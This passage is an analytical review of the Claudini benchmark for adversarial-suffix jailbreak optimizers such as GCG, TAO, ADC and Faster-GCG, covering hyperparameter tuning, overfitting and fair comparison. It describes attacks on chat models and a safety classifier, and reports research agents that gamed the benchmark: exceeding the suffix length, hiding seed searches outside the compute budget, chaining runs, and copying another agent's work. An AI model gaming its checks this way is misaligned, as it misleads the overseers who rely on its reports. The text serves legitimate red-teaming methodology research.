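In this test, the optimizer must make the model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, excluding control tokens and sequences that change when converted to text and back. The model's whole input is a 15-token suffix, with no request or system prompt. Each attack may use up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

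The targets are random so that the test measures only search. With the usual jailbreak target, an affirmative opening, a method can do well by exploiting the fact that chat models often write such openings anyway. The task is possible in principle because a 15-token suffix has room for the target and a short instruction to repeat it.

The budget is also close to what the methods' designers intended. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it allows about 555 GCG steps with 512 candidates each, compared with 500 steps in the original setting. A lack of compute therefore can't explain a poor result for GCG.

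*Claudini* selected 25 methods for tuning, mainly by their average loss with default settings. It left out Probe Sampling, which screens candidates with a small draft model, because tuning it would also mean trying different draft models. It ran 100 tuning trials per method on Qwen-2.5-7B, using Optuna, a program that selects the next settings to try based on the results so far. *Claudini* then tested the 12 best tuned configurations on targets held out from tuning, using five models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

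The reported losses appear to be averages per target token, although the paper's formula gives a sum. The weakest methods have losses between 10 and 15 on Llama-2, and a model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4 per token. If the reported losses were sums over ten tokens, the weakest methods would average only 1 to 1.5 per token, which seems too low for methods that perform so poorly.

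On this reading, most of the methods never come close to making the model produce the target. GCG's default average loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.2% per token. Tuning raises that to 3.8%, but the probability of the whole ten-token target is still less than one in a hundred trillion. The benchmark mostly compares how far each search lowers the loss before the budget runs out.

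### Default and tuned results

The table gives the average held-out loss over the five models, and the rank, of each of the 12 methods with tuned results. "I-GCG" here means the 2024 method that rescales gradients, and I-GCG-LSGM is a variant that scales gradients down at the model's normalization layers. MC-GCG is Jia and colleagues' multi-token method, MAC is GCG with momentum, and TAO is Xu and colleagues' attack. ADC is a continuous relaxation, described below.

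| Method | Default loss (rank) | Tuned loss (rank) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 (1) | 2.97 (3) | −0.26 |
| TAO | 3.26 (2) | 3.46 (6) | +0.20 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 (3) | 2.51 (1) | −0.92 |
| AttnGCG | 3.76 (4) | 3.68 (7) | −0.08 |
| MAC | 3.85 (5) | 2.74 (2) | −1.11 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 (6) | 3.20 (4) | −0.68 |
| GCG | 4.43 (7) | 3.26 (5) | −1.17 |
| ADC | 4.47 (8) | 6.03 (12) | +1.56 |
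| MAGIC | 5.18 (9) | 4.56 (9) | −0.62 |
| DeGCG | 5.33 (10) | 5.37 (11) | +0.04 |
| Mask-GCG | 5.62 (11) | 5.18 (10) | −0.44 |
| SM-GCG | 5.71 (12) | 4.24 (8) | −1.47 |

Seven entries beat GCG with its default settings: the six above it in the table, and Probe Sampling at 4.10. After tuning, GCG beats five of them, ties TAO, and trails only I-GCG-LSGM, by 0.03. On this task, 100 trials of tuning GCG's own settings therefore help about as much as three years of published improvements to it.

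The improvements still have some value, since comparing tuned GCG with untuned competitors unfairly favors GCG. When both sides are tuned, I-GCG, MAC, I-GCG-LSGM and MC-GCG all stay ahead of GCG, though MC-GCG's loss is only 0.06 lower. The next table shows how a method's lead over GCG changes depending on which of the two is tuned, with positive numbers meaning that the method has a lower loss than GCG.

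| Method | Neither tuned | Only the method tuned | Only GCG tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 1.00 | 1.92 | −0.17 | 0.75 |
| MAC | 0.58 | 1.69 | −0.59 | 0.52 |
| TAO | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| ADC | −0.04 | −1.60 | −1.21 | −2.77 |

The second column is the most worrying because researchers normally tune their own method until it works well, then run GCG with its published settings. This would give I-GCG a lead of 1.92, more than twice its lead when both methods are tuned, and would more than triple MAC's lead.

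I-GCG and MAC have similar leads in the first and last columns, so comparing methods at their default settings would have given roughly the right answer for them. The same comparison would have misled readers about TAO, which has the largest default lead of the four but loses all of it after tuning.

Tuning reverses 17 of the 66 pairs formed by the 12 methods, so most of the overall order is preserved. Most reversals involve methods that were fairly close before tuning, and the top four after tuning all came from the top half. The largest moves are by TAO and ADC, which each fall four places, and by SM-GCG, another momentum variant, which rises four.

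### Reading the gaps against the spread

*Claudini* gives a standard deviation for every method on every model, and many are large. GCG's loss on Qwen-2.5-7B is 7.62 ± 1.9 with default settings and 5.32 ± 1.5 with tuned ones, so the two ranges overlap. The overlap alone doesn't make the difference unreliable, because a standard deviation describes how much individual results vary, and the uncertainty of an average also depends on the number of results.

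If $s_m$ is the standard deviation on model $m$ and each average covers $n$ independent results, then the standard error of a five-model average is

$$SE = \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{s_m^2}{n}}$$

The standard error of a difference between two such averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table uses this formula with $n = 5$, the number of random targets that *Claudini*'s coding agents trained on. With 20 results per model, the standard errors would be half as large.

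| Comparison | Difference in loss | Standard error if n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, default against tuned | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| MAC, default against tuned | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| I-GCG, default against tuned | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| TAO, tuned against default | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| ADC, tuned against default | 1.56 | 0.61 |
| Tuned GCG against tuned I-GCG | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Tuned MAC against tuned I-GCG | 0.23 | 0.34 |

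Even with so few results, the gains for GCG, MAC and I-GCG are more than twice their standard errors, and so is ADC's loss. TAO's change is well within the noise, so the results don't show that tuning made it worse, only that 100 trials found nothing better than its published settings. The results also don't establish that tuned GCG is better than tuned TAO, despite its 0.20 lead, or which tuned method is best. Tuned I-GCG is probably better than tuned GCG, but the evidence for that is weaker.

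These standard errors may be too large, because every method presumably faced the same targets, and a paired comparison would cancel some of the variation in difficulty. They also don't account for variation between hyperparameter searches. Each tuned result depends on the settings found by one search of 100 trials, and another search might find better or worse settings, which might change the ranking.

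### Settings chosen on one model

All the tuning took place on Qwen-2.5-7B, so its results are best considered separately. The last two columns average the losses on the other four models.

| Method | Qwen, default | Qwen, tuned | Other four, default | Other four, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 5.32 | 3.63 | 2.75 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 2.58 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 4.36 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
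| TAO | 5.16 | 5.55 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 5.24 | 3.43 | 6.23 |

About 40% of GCG's average gain comes from Qwen, the model used for tuning, but GCG's loss also falls on each of the other four models. Without Qwen, tuned GCG has a lower average loss than any untuned method, with TAO a close second at 2.79. The main result therefore doesn't depend on testing GCG on the model used to tune it.

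Which tuned method ranks first depends on whether the comparison includes the model used for tuning. I-GCG ranks first across all five models, but MAC ranks first across the four that were not used for tuning. I-GCG's lead is due to its very low loss on Qwen.

ADC is the extreme case, since it gained more on Qwen than any other tuned method but got worse on all four other models. On Llama-2-7B its loss rose from 6.63 to 10.89, which is worse than giving every token the same probability. ADC's tuned average of 6.03 is therefore a poor estimate of what tuning can do. Its settings may need adjusting for each model. With default settings, its loss already ranges from 8.62 on Qwen to 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, the lowest that any method in the benchmark reached on that model.

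The five-model average gives more weight to models with high losses. Lowering the loss by 2.3 on Qwen changes the average more than any possible improvement on Gemma-2-2B, where default GCG's loss is already 1.78. *Claudini* therefore plots each method's median rank as well as its average loss.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Several of the 33 methods contain parts designed for jailbreaking, and *Claudini* removes or replaces most of these so that every method does the same job. This isolates the search, but it can also remove what made a method strong.

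TAO shows how much can go. Xu and colleagues' attack has a new rule for choosing tokens, which prefers swaps that line up with the downhill direction, and a loss function with two stages. One stage pushes the model away from refusals, and the other pushes it away from answers that only look harmful. The benchmark keeps the token rule and drops the two-stage loss. Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately:

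| Version | ASR | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG's token rule, with target text that admits harm | 55% | 702 |
| TAO's token rule, with the same target text | 65% | 620 |
| TAO's token rule, with the refusal stage instead | 100% | 261 |
| Full method | 100% | 243 |

The token rule accounts for 10 of the 45 percentage points between GCG and the full method. All the rates in this test are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 requests, so those 10 points would be two requests. *Claudini* found that tuned GCG matches TAO, but this result applies to the token rule and is little evidence about the complete attack.

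Jia and colleagues' method also loses its special starting suffix and target text. Xu and colleagues found that, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method succeeded on 100% of requests when it started from a suffix carried over from an easier request, but on 68% when it started from a fixed suffix, even though the fixed-suffix runs could take up to 1,000 steps.

Some methods rank high in one comparison and low in another. PRS was the strongest attack in Boreiko and colleagues' jailbreak comparison, but without its template and special starting suffixes it does worse than GCG on random targets, averaging 12.33 against GCG's 4.43. *Claudini* warns that a method that ranks poorly in its comparison isn't necessarily weak.

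Some adaptations could hurt the search. SlotGCG normally inserts its tokens at chosen places inside the request. Since the benchmark has no request, *Claudini* fills half of the suffix with fixed random tokens and lets SlotGCG choose where to put the rest. SlotGCG can therefore optimize only seven or eight tokens, while GCG can optimize all 15, and this difference partly accounts for SlotGCG's average of about 11.2.

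A lower loss on random targets does not guarantee a higher ASR. *Claudini* also attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. I-GCG succeeded on 48% of 40 held-out requests, MAC on 40% and TAO on 30%, although TAO had reached a lower loss than both with default settings on random targets. Forty requests are too few to be sure of the order, but there is no sign that TAO's lower loss led to a higher ASR.

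### Faster-GCG

Li and colleagues report that Faster-GCG beats GCG on all five models they tested, in both loss and graded success. On a different set of requests, with the same settings and four of the five models, Faster-GCG's average grade was 59.0% and GCG's was 53.4%.

In *Claudini*, default Faster-GCG does far worse than GCG.

| Model | GCG | Faster-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 10.65 |
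| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 12.38 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 15.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 12.09 |

Faster-GCG's average is about 10.8, which puts it behind AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. The result on Llama-2-7B is the most puzzling, because both papers tested that model. Li and colleagues found the largest gain in grade there, but Faster-GCG now does worse on it than a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

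The benchmark's budget allows more than eight times the 32,000 evaluations that Li and colleagues designed Faster-GCG for, and in their own tests its lead over GCG had already shrunk at 512 candidates per step. A larger budget should let GCG catch up, which would explain a smaller lead, but it shouldn't make Faster-GCG fail.

Uneven tuning probably inflated Faster-GCG's original lead somewhat. Li and colleagues tried four weights for its distance penalty on Llama-2-7B, using the same requests as in their main comparison, and only the weight they adopted put it clearly ahead of GCG. They report no similar search over GCG's shortlist size. They kept the chosen weight for the other four models, where Faster-GCG led by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 7.8 on Llama-2-7B. However, its lead on the additional requests suggests that the improvement isn't just a product of selection.

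None of this explains Faster-GCG's loss of 12.38. If GCG's settings were bad in Li and colleagues' test, a fairer test would improve GCG's score but leave Faster-GCG's unchanged. The cause must be a difference between the two tests of Faster-GCG, in either the task or the code.

The difference in tasks is a plausible explanation. Li and colleagues report final losses between 0.25 and 0.98 for GCG and Faster-GCG, on targets that are natural outputs for chat models. The benchmark uses random targets, to which the model initially assigns extremely low probability. A penalty that keeps each swap close to the current token may help with small corrections but trap a search that needs to move far. Faster-GCG also samples mostly from the top of its shortlist, so a badly ranked shortlist hurts it more than it hurts GCG.

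Differences in the code could also be responsible. The distance penalty has a fixed weight, but the size of the gradient depends on how the code calculates the loss. Averaging the loss over ten target tokens instead of summing it makes the gradient ten times smaller, so the penalty becomes ten times as strong relative to the gradient. *Claudini* also cites the 2024 version of the Faster-GCG paper, which Li and colleagues have since revised, so the default settings may differ. Faster-GCG is also fragile. In Li and colleagues' own test, removing its record of tried suffixes more than doubled the loss on Llama-2-7B.

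A tuned result for Faster-GCG might have helped separate these causes. It was probably among the 25 tuned methods, since its default rank was high enough, but it isn't among the 12 with held-out results. If it was tuned, 100 trials weren't enough to bring it into the top 12 on Qwen, which suggests that bad defaults weren't its only problem.

### ADC

ADC comes from Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*. It gives each suffix position a set of weights over the whole vocabulary and improves them by gradient descent. To make the final conversion to real tokens less damaging, it removes more of the weights as the search succeeds. If the model still predicts $m$ target tokens wrongly, each position keeps about

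$$S = e^{m}$$

nonzero weights. With ten wrong tokens that is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. With none wrong, one token remains.

Hu and colleagues compared ADC with GCG at its standard 512 candidates and 500 steps. They ran ADC from 16 starting points for up to 5,000 steps, which they put at 93% of GCG's compute. That percentage is correct, although the paper lists 2.57 million forward passes for GCG, ten times the actual number. ADC+ uses eight starting points, then runs 100 steps of GCG if the search hasn't succeeded.

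| Model | Test | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | jailbreak | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | exact string | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | jailbreak | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | exact string | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | jailbreak | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | exact string | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

The headline result, ADC's 42-point lead on Llama-2-7B, conflicts less than it seems to with *Claudini*, where default ADC and GCG have almost the same average loss. *Claudini*'s task of forcing random tokens resembles the exact-string test more than the jailbreak test, and on exact strings ADC lost to GCG on Llama-2-7B in Hu and colleagues' own experiment. In *Claudini*, ADC also loses to GCG on that model, 6.63 to 4.15. It beats GCG on three of the other four models, just as it won on both other models in the exact-string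 test, but a large deficit on Qwen and Llama-2 cancels those wins in the average.

Hu and colleagues say they added the GCG stage because ADC slows down when the loss is already low. A jailbreak can succeed without the last reduction in loss, since the model may comply in slightly different words, but producing an exact string requires it. The version in *Claudini* appears to be plain ADC without the GCG stage, which raised the exact-string rate on Llama-2 from 32.6% to 75.4%.

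The implementations could also differ, although the different learning rates they list for ADC are equivalent. Hu and colleagues give a learning rate of 10, while *Claudini* lists the default as 160. *Claudini* averages the loss over the 16 starting points, which divides the gradient for each one by 16, so a learning rate 16 times as high gives the same step size.

The rule for removing weights is harder to reconcile with the published formula. In its pseudocode for a method built on ADC, *Claudini* keeps $2^{m}$ weights, where $m$ is the number of wrong tokens smoothed over many steps, and attributes this rule to Hu and colleagues. With ten wrong tokens, the rule keeps 1,024 weights, while the published formula keeps 22,000. If the benchmark's ADC follows the same rule, it restricts the search much earlier. Hu and colleagues' released code may differ from their paper in the same way, in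 which case *Claudini* would be reproducing ADC faithfully.

In the original comparison, Hu and colleagues tested four learning rates and four momentum values for ADC on the same requests as in the main result. They knew that ADC depended on these settings, since without momentum it succeeded on only 4.0% of requests for Llama-2-7B. They ran GCG with its standard settings and report no comparable search for it. On HarmBench, they compared ADC+'s 92% on Llama-2-7B with a GCG score of 34.5% taken from the benchmark's earlier results. Beyer and colleagues later got 91% from GCG on 100 HarmBench requests for that model, with the whitespace token in place. Their figure is more generous because they counted success at any step, but the gap between the two GCG scores is large enough to suggest that the borrowed baseline was weak.

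### Which explanation the evidence supports

The original papers may not have tuned GCG enough, the benchmark may use default settings that don't suit its task, or the benchmark's code may differ from the original code. All three could be true, and each would explain a different part of the results.

*Claudini* keeps the code, the task and the budget fixed, so the fall in GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26 must be due to the settings or chance. This is solid evidence that GCG's defaults are a poor choice for random targets, and that a comparison at default settings on this task exaggerates the benefit of methods such as TAO. It isn't direct evidence that GCG was under-tuned in the jailbreak papers, because Zou and colleagues developed GCG for jailbreaks and its settings could be close to the best for them.

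The objection to the jailbreak papers is that their tuning was uneven. Li and colleagues report how Faster-GCG responds to different settings, and Hu and colleagues do the same for ADC. On Llama-2-7B, poor settings would have nearly erased Faster-GCG's lead and left ADC far behind GCG. Neither paper reports a similar search for GCG. The reported leads are therefore likely inflated, but we don't know by how much. Finding out would require tuning GCG on jailbreak targets and repeating the original comparisons.

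For ADC, the change of task explains most of the apparent disagreement, because the original paper shows the same pattern on exact strings. ADC's default settings probably also limit its performance, since *Claudini*'s coding agents reached average losses as low as 1.85 with methods built on it. Those methods add gradient rescaling as well as new settings, so tuning doesn't account for all of the improvement.

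For Faster-GCG, the available results can't separate an unsuitable task from a difference in code, but two more runs could. One would use Li and colleagues' released code on the benchmark's random targets, and the other would use *Claudini*'s version on Llama-2-7B with the original jailbreak requests and settings. If the released code also ended with a loss near 12 on Llama-2-7B, the cause would be the task. If *Claudini*'s version failed to reproduce the original loss of 0.268, the cause would be the reimplementation.

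## How tuning can mislead

The automatic search behind *Claudini*'s tuned results can find good settings but overestimate how well they perform. It can also find settings that work well only under the conditions of the search.

### How Bayesian search works

Unlike random search, Bayesian search uses earlier results to choose which configuration to try next. After each run of the attack, it updates a statistical model of which settings do well and uses that model to propose the next settings.

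*Claudini* used the program Optuna but doesn't specify which of its search algorithms. Optuna's default is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) describes as widely used.

1. Run some random configurations as a warm-up.
2. Split all the trials so far into a good group, such as the 15% with the lowest loss, and the rest.
3. Estimate how common each region of the settings is within each group.
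4. Propose a configuration that is common in the good group and rare in the other, run it, and return to step 2.

In the notation of *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), the two estimates are

$$\ell(\lambda)=p(\lambda \mid y<\beta), \qquad g(\lambda)=p(\lambda \mid y\geq\beta)$$

where $\lambda$ is a configuration, $y$ is its measured loss and $\beta$ is the loss that separates the groups. TPE looks for a high ratio of $\ell$ to $g$. Suppose that after 100 trials, 6 of the 15 good ones used a large batch, compared with 17 of the other 85. The shares are 40% and 20%, so the ratio is 2 and the search will favour large batches.

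The extra guidance can help a good deal. In *Parameter-Efficient Deep Learning for Ultrasound-Based Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026), TPE beat random search by three percentage points when each had 500 trials. But TPE sorts trials by their measured loss, so one lucky result can put a mediocre configuration in the good group and lead TPE to try more configurations like it.

### Why the best trial looks better than it is

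Suppose that *n* configurations are all equally good, with a true average loss of $\mu$, and that each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest of the *n* measured losses is then, on average,

$$\mu - \sigma\, m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. It is about 1.5 for 10 trials, 2.5 for 100 and 3.5 for 2,500. The search seems to make progress although no configuration is better than any other.

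GCG's default loss on Qwen-2.5-7B averages 7.62 with a standard deviation of 1.9, so an average over five targets has a standard error of 0.85. If 100 configurations were all as good as the default, the best of them would show a loss of about 5.5 by chance. GCG's loss after tuning, measured on held-out targets, is 5.32. A tester who saw only the best tuning score could therefore not tell luck from improvement.

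This example overstates the problem, because a target that is hard for every configuration gives none of them an advantage. The noise that matters comes from how well each configuration happens to suit the particular targets and random choices.

In practice some configurations really are better. If their true losses vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and both the true losses and the noise are normally distributed, the share of the winner's apparent advantage over the average configuration that is real is, on average,

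$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With equal amounts of real variation and noise, half of the advantage disappears on a new test.

The lowest tuning loss across all 25 methods and 2,500 trials in *Claudini* was 1.41, from trial 91 of I-GCG. The tuned I-GCG had a loss of 2.24 on held-out targets for the same model, compared with 4.04 for the default settings. The improvement was therefore real, but smaller than the tuning loss suggested.

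### A wrong score and a wrong choice

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate two problems. One is meta-overfitting, the gap between the winner's score during tuning and its true performance. The other is overtuning, which occurs when the search replaces a configuration with one that scores better but is actually worse. If $\lambda^*_t$ is the leading configuration after *t* trials, then

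$$\text{meta-overfitting} = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t)-\text{val}(\lambda^*_t)$$

$$\text{overtuning} = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t)-\min_{t'\leq t}\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

where "val" is the error measured during tuning and "test" is the true error, which a held-out test estimates. Suppose that the leader after 20 trials has a tuning loss of 3.0 and a held-out loss of 3.4. A new leader then reaches 2.5 in tuning. If its held-out loss is 3.3, its score is too optimistic by 0.8 but switching was right. If its held-out loss is 3.9, the search has made the attack worse by 0.5.

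Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven studies of ordinary machine learning. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never produced a noticeable real improvement. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, but about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off, and larger datasets made it less likely. Bayesian search overtuned slightly more often than random search, but the damage was smaller.

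In *Claudini*, the tuning loss kept falling while the held-out loss stalled. This is clear meta-overfitting, but it doesn't mean that later choices were worse than earlier ones. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) found a similar pattern in ordinary machine learning and traced it to a weak correlation between tuning and test error. In one example, the correlation was weak among configurations with low error. Once a search has eliminated the bad settings, the real differences between the remaining ones may be smaller than the noise.

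### Overfitting to the targets

I-GCG-LSGM, the gradient-scaling version of I-GCG, has results for both the tuning targets and new ones. The last row averages the results for the four models not used for tuning.

| Where the loss was measured | Default | Tuned | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tuning targets | 3.78 | 1.70 | 2.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, held-out targets | 4.02 | 2.45 | 1.57 |
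| Four other models, held-out targets | 3.02 | 3.10 | −0.08 |

The improvement on Qwen fell from 2.08 on the tuning targets to 1.57 on the new targets, so about three-quarters of it remained. The difference of 0.51 is the best estimate of how much the search overfitted to the tuning targets, but it is rough. If there were five tuning targets, as there were for the coding agents, the tuned loss of 1.70 alone has a standard error of about 0.6.

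A hyperparameter search can fit its targets less closely when it has few settings to tune. A token-level optimizer usually has about ten, and a setting such as batch size or temperature affects every target in much the same way. By contrast, *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) tuned more than 50 million settings, one for each parameter of an image classifier, on 50 validation images. The classifier labeled all 50 correctly but did much worse on the test set.

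Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, argue that tuning on the test set usually causes only mild overfitting. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 configurations, then compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the two choices tied on test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same configuration. Choosing on the test set gave a significant advantage, but it was mostly smaller than the normal variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned the same way.

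This supports comparing methods that all had the same kind of tuning, even if their scores are somewhat inflated. It does not support comparing a new method tuned on the test prompts with GCG at its defaults, and Fregonara and colleagues say that mixing the two kinds of tuning favours the models tuned on test data. Their test sets were also much larger than five targets. On MRPC, a paraphrase benchmark built from about 4,000 examples, the two choices tied in only 13% of runs.

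Tuning on very few cases can favor a method that performs poorly on new ones. *Claudini* used a single training request for its attack on the safety classifier GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. TAO had the lowest loss of the listed methods on that request, 0.01, but the highest average loss on 40 held-out requests, 1.23. The best agent-written method had a higher loss on the training request, 0.13, but averaged 0.23 on the held-out requests. Choosing by loss on the training request would have selected TAO, which had the lowest ASR in the table.

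Held-out cases stop being an independent test if researchers use them to choose a winner. In the same test, *Claudini* reports whichever method from each agent run had the highest ASR on the 40 held-out requests. If ten methods each had a true rate of 70% and independent errors, the highest observed rate would average about 81%. The methods' errors are actually correlated because they were tested on the same requests, so the bias is probably smaller. The strongest published method was also the best of 33 on those requests, which inflates its rate too. Selection alone probably doesn't explain a lead of 80% to 48%. These rates still call for caution because the paper's main table gives 75% for the best method from the first agent run, while its appendix gives 40% for the same method.

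### Overfitting to a model

In the table above, the tuned settings for I-GCG-LSGM generalized to new targets on Qwen but did not improve results on the four other models. Testing only on held-out targets on Qwen would not have revealed the lack of improvement on other models.

ADC is a worse case, since the settings that improved it on Qwen made it worse on all four other models. This is probably because gradients can differ in size between models, so a learning rate that suits one may overshoot on another. GCG uses gradients only to rank tokens, and the ranking stays the same if every gradient doubles.

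Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the tuning. A tester who wants the strongest attack on Qwen should use settings fitted to Qwen.

### Overfitting to random seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting suffix and the tokens that GCG draws from each shortlist, so reusing a seed repeats the same search. Unlike a good batch size, a seed that works on one target gives no reason to expect success on another. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated searches, so trying many of them gives the optimizer more chances to succeed by luck.

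Fregonara and colleagues cite an earlier study of image classifiers that tried up to 10,000 seeds. Accuracy varied little across seeds on average, but seeds with unusually good or bad accuracy were easy to find. Fregonara and colleagues also tuned the seed, so their mild results already account for some of this effect, though they tried only 30 configurations per run.

Trying several seeds is legitimate when it is part of the attack. An optimizer may restart from several random suffixes on each target and keep the best result, as long as every restart counts towards its budget. Results become misleading when a tester finds a lucky seed during tuning and then reports a single run with that seed as the method's normal performance.

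### "Tuned" depends on the tuner

The best conventionally tuned method in *Claudini* had an average held-out loss of 2.51 across five models. AI coding agents, which could change the code as well as the settings, reached 1.85. They repeatedly wrote a new version, ran it and read the result. They mostly recombined parts of published attacks and retuned them. At least 87 of the 124 versions in the main run changed only settings.

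The gap between 2.51 and 1.85 may reflect more than better tuning, because the two searches differed in several other ways. Optuna tuned each published method separately and couldn't combine methods. The agents could read the code and results of all 33 methods, and *Claudini* set no limit on how much text they processed. One run with the model GPT-5.5 used 260 million tokens.

The agent behind the 1.85 result also worked on three models in turn, while Optuna used only Qwen. The fairest comparison is therefore on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which neither search used. The two agent-written methods that tie at 1.85 average 0.54 and 1.09 there, against 1.62 for the best conventionally tuned method, so their lead isn't just a result of searching on more models. But on Llama-2-7B their losses are 4.17 and 4.49, worse than tuned GCG's 3.05, even though 44 of the agent's 100 experiments ran on that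 model.

Much of the gain came early, when the agent combined published methods and did some retuning. A version from the fifteenth experiment, when the agent had worked only on Qwen, already had an average loss of 1.88 across the five models. The many later adjustments cut the loss on the Qwen tuning targets from 0.54 to 0.12 but improved the five-model average by only 0.03.

Another test comes closer to comparing tuners alone. When *Claudini* gave GPT-5.5 only GCG and internet access, the agent mostly adjusted GCG's settings and got no lower than 6.03 on the Qwen tuning targets. GCG tuned by Optuna reached 5.32 on held-out targets. This is a single run, but it provides no evidence that the agent chose settings better than conventional search did. With access to all the published methods, the same agent reached 1.06.

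*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of tuner on a different task, training a small language model. Each had 24 hours of GPU time and three runs. The score is bits per byte, which measures how well the trained model predicts text, and lower is better. All searches started from about 0.991.

| Tuner | What it could change | Average best score |
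|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | any of the training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | any of the training code | 0.9770 |

When the Qwen agent could change only the 14 settings, it barely improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. It improved much more when it was allowed to edit the code. Ferreira and colleagues say that even Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE, but the two are effectively tied, since the difference is 0.0002 and the standard deviations are about ten times as large. *Claudini*'s main results also come from Opus 4.6, which had a large library of attacks to combine in that work.

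Tuning results also vary by chance between runs of the same tuner. CMA-ES, another conventional search method, produced the best single run among the conventional tuners, at 0.9741, but also a mediocre one, at 0.9829. Anyone who ran it only once could have reported either as the tuned result.

To isolate the effect of tuning on attacks, researchers would have to let Optuna and an agent adjust the same settings of the same method for the same number of trials. They could also run Optuna on the agents' combined methods to see how much of the remaining advantage comes from the combination.

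### When an agent games the score

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that raises the measured score without a matching improvement in the real goal. It also occurs outside attack research. On tasks of speeding up code for graphics cards, the paper measured reward-hacking rates of 55%, 39% and 32% for three successive versions of an AI research agent. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that tasks scored by an automatic checker, which agents can often read and modify, test research skill but also invite reward hacking.

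In *Claudini*'s first run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the agent stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions and began to exploit the test. It used a longer suffix than the length the instructions fixed for every method, so the lower loss came partly from the extra tokens.

The agent also searched over random seeds and wrote the best one into its method. Each attack had a fixed compute budget, but the runs spent on rejected seeds didn't count towards it. The seed search lowered the loss on the single training request from 1.19, the best legitimate result, to 0.60.

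Finally, it started each run from the best suffix of the run before, and the loss on the training request fell to 0.03. Every run was supposed to solve the problem within its own budget, but runs chained this way also benefit from the computation of all the earlier ones. After 50 such runs, the last suffix may reflect up to 50 times the permitted computation.

*Claudini* reports that these tricks didn't work in the held-out test. Lucky seeds and inherited, partly optimized suffixes are specific to one request, so they don't help with new ones. A longer suffix could help with new requests too, so the test has to enforce the length limit to catch that trick.

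Testing on held-out targets also failed to reveal a shortcut that the rules allowed. In the random-target test, the suffix is longer than the target, and within eight attempts GPT-5.5 produced a version that placed the target in the starting suffix. Language models readily repeat text from their input, so the search began close to a solution. This shortcut works for any target that fits in the suffix, including held-out ones. The loss was 0.09 on the tuning targets and 0.04 on the held-out targets, lower than any other agent's method in the comparison.

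*Claudini* accepted the shortcut as valid but left it out of the main comparison because the benchmark was meant to measure search. It also tested the methods on prompt injection, in which text planted in a document is meant to override the user's instructions. On that task, the shortcut version did worse than the best conventionally tuned attack. GPT-5.5's best version without the shortcut beat that attack on the larger of the two models tested, 92% to 82%.

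GPT-5.5 also broke the separation between experiments. During the run that was supposed to start from GCG alone, it inspected the solutions of another agent on the same machines and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point. A held-out test wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a copied method can also work well on new targets. The agent would have appeared able to invent a method from GCG alone when it had copied that method from another agent.

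## Rules for tuning competing methods fairly

A held-out test can show whether tuning improved a method, but not whether its competitors had an equal chance to improve. Researchers can define an equal chance in at least four ways. They can run every method with its published settings, give each the same number of tuning trials or the same amount of computation for tuning, or make each method choose its own settings during the attack. The definition they use can determine which method performs best.

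Much of the evidence for these rules comes from research on optimizers that train neural networks. Those optimizers adjust a model's weights, while token-level optimizers change only its input, but both have settings that researchers must choose before comparing methods.

### What the best of several trials gains

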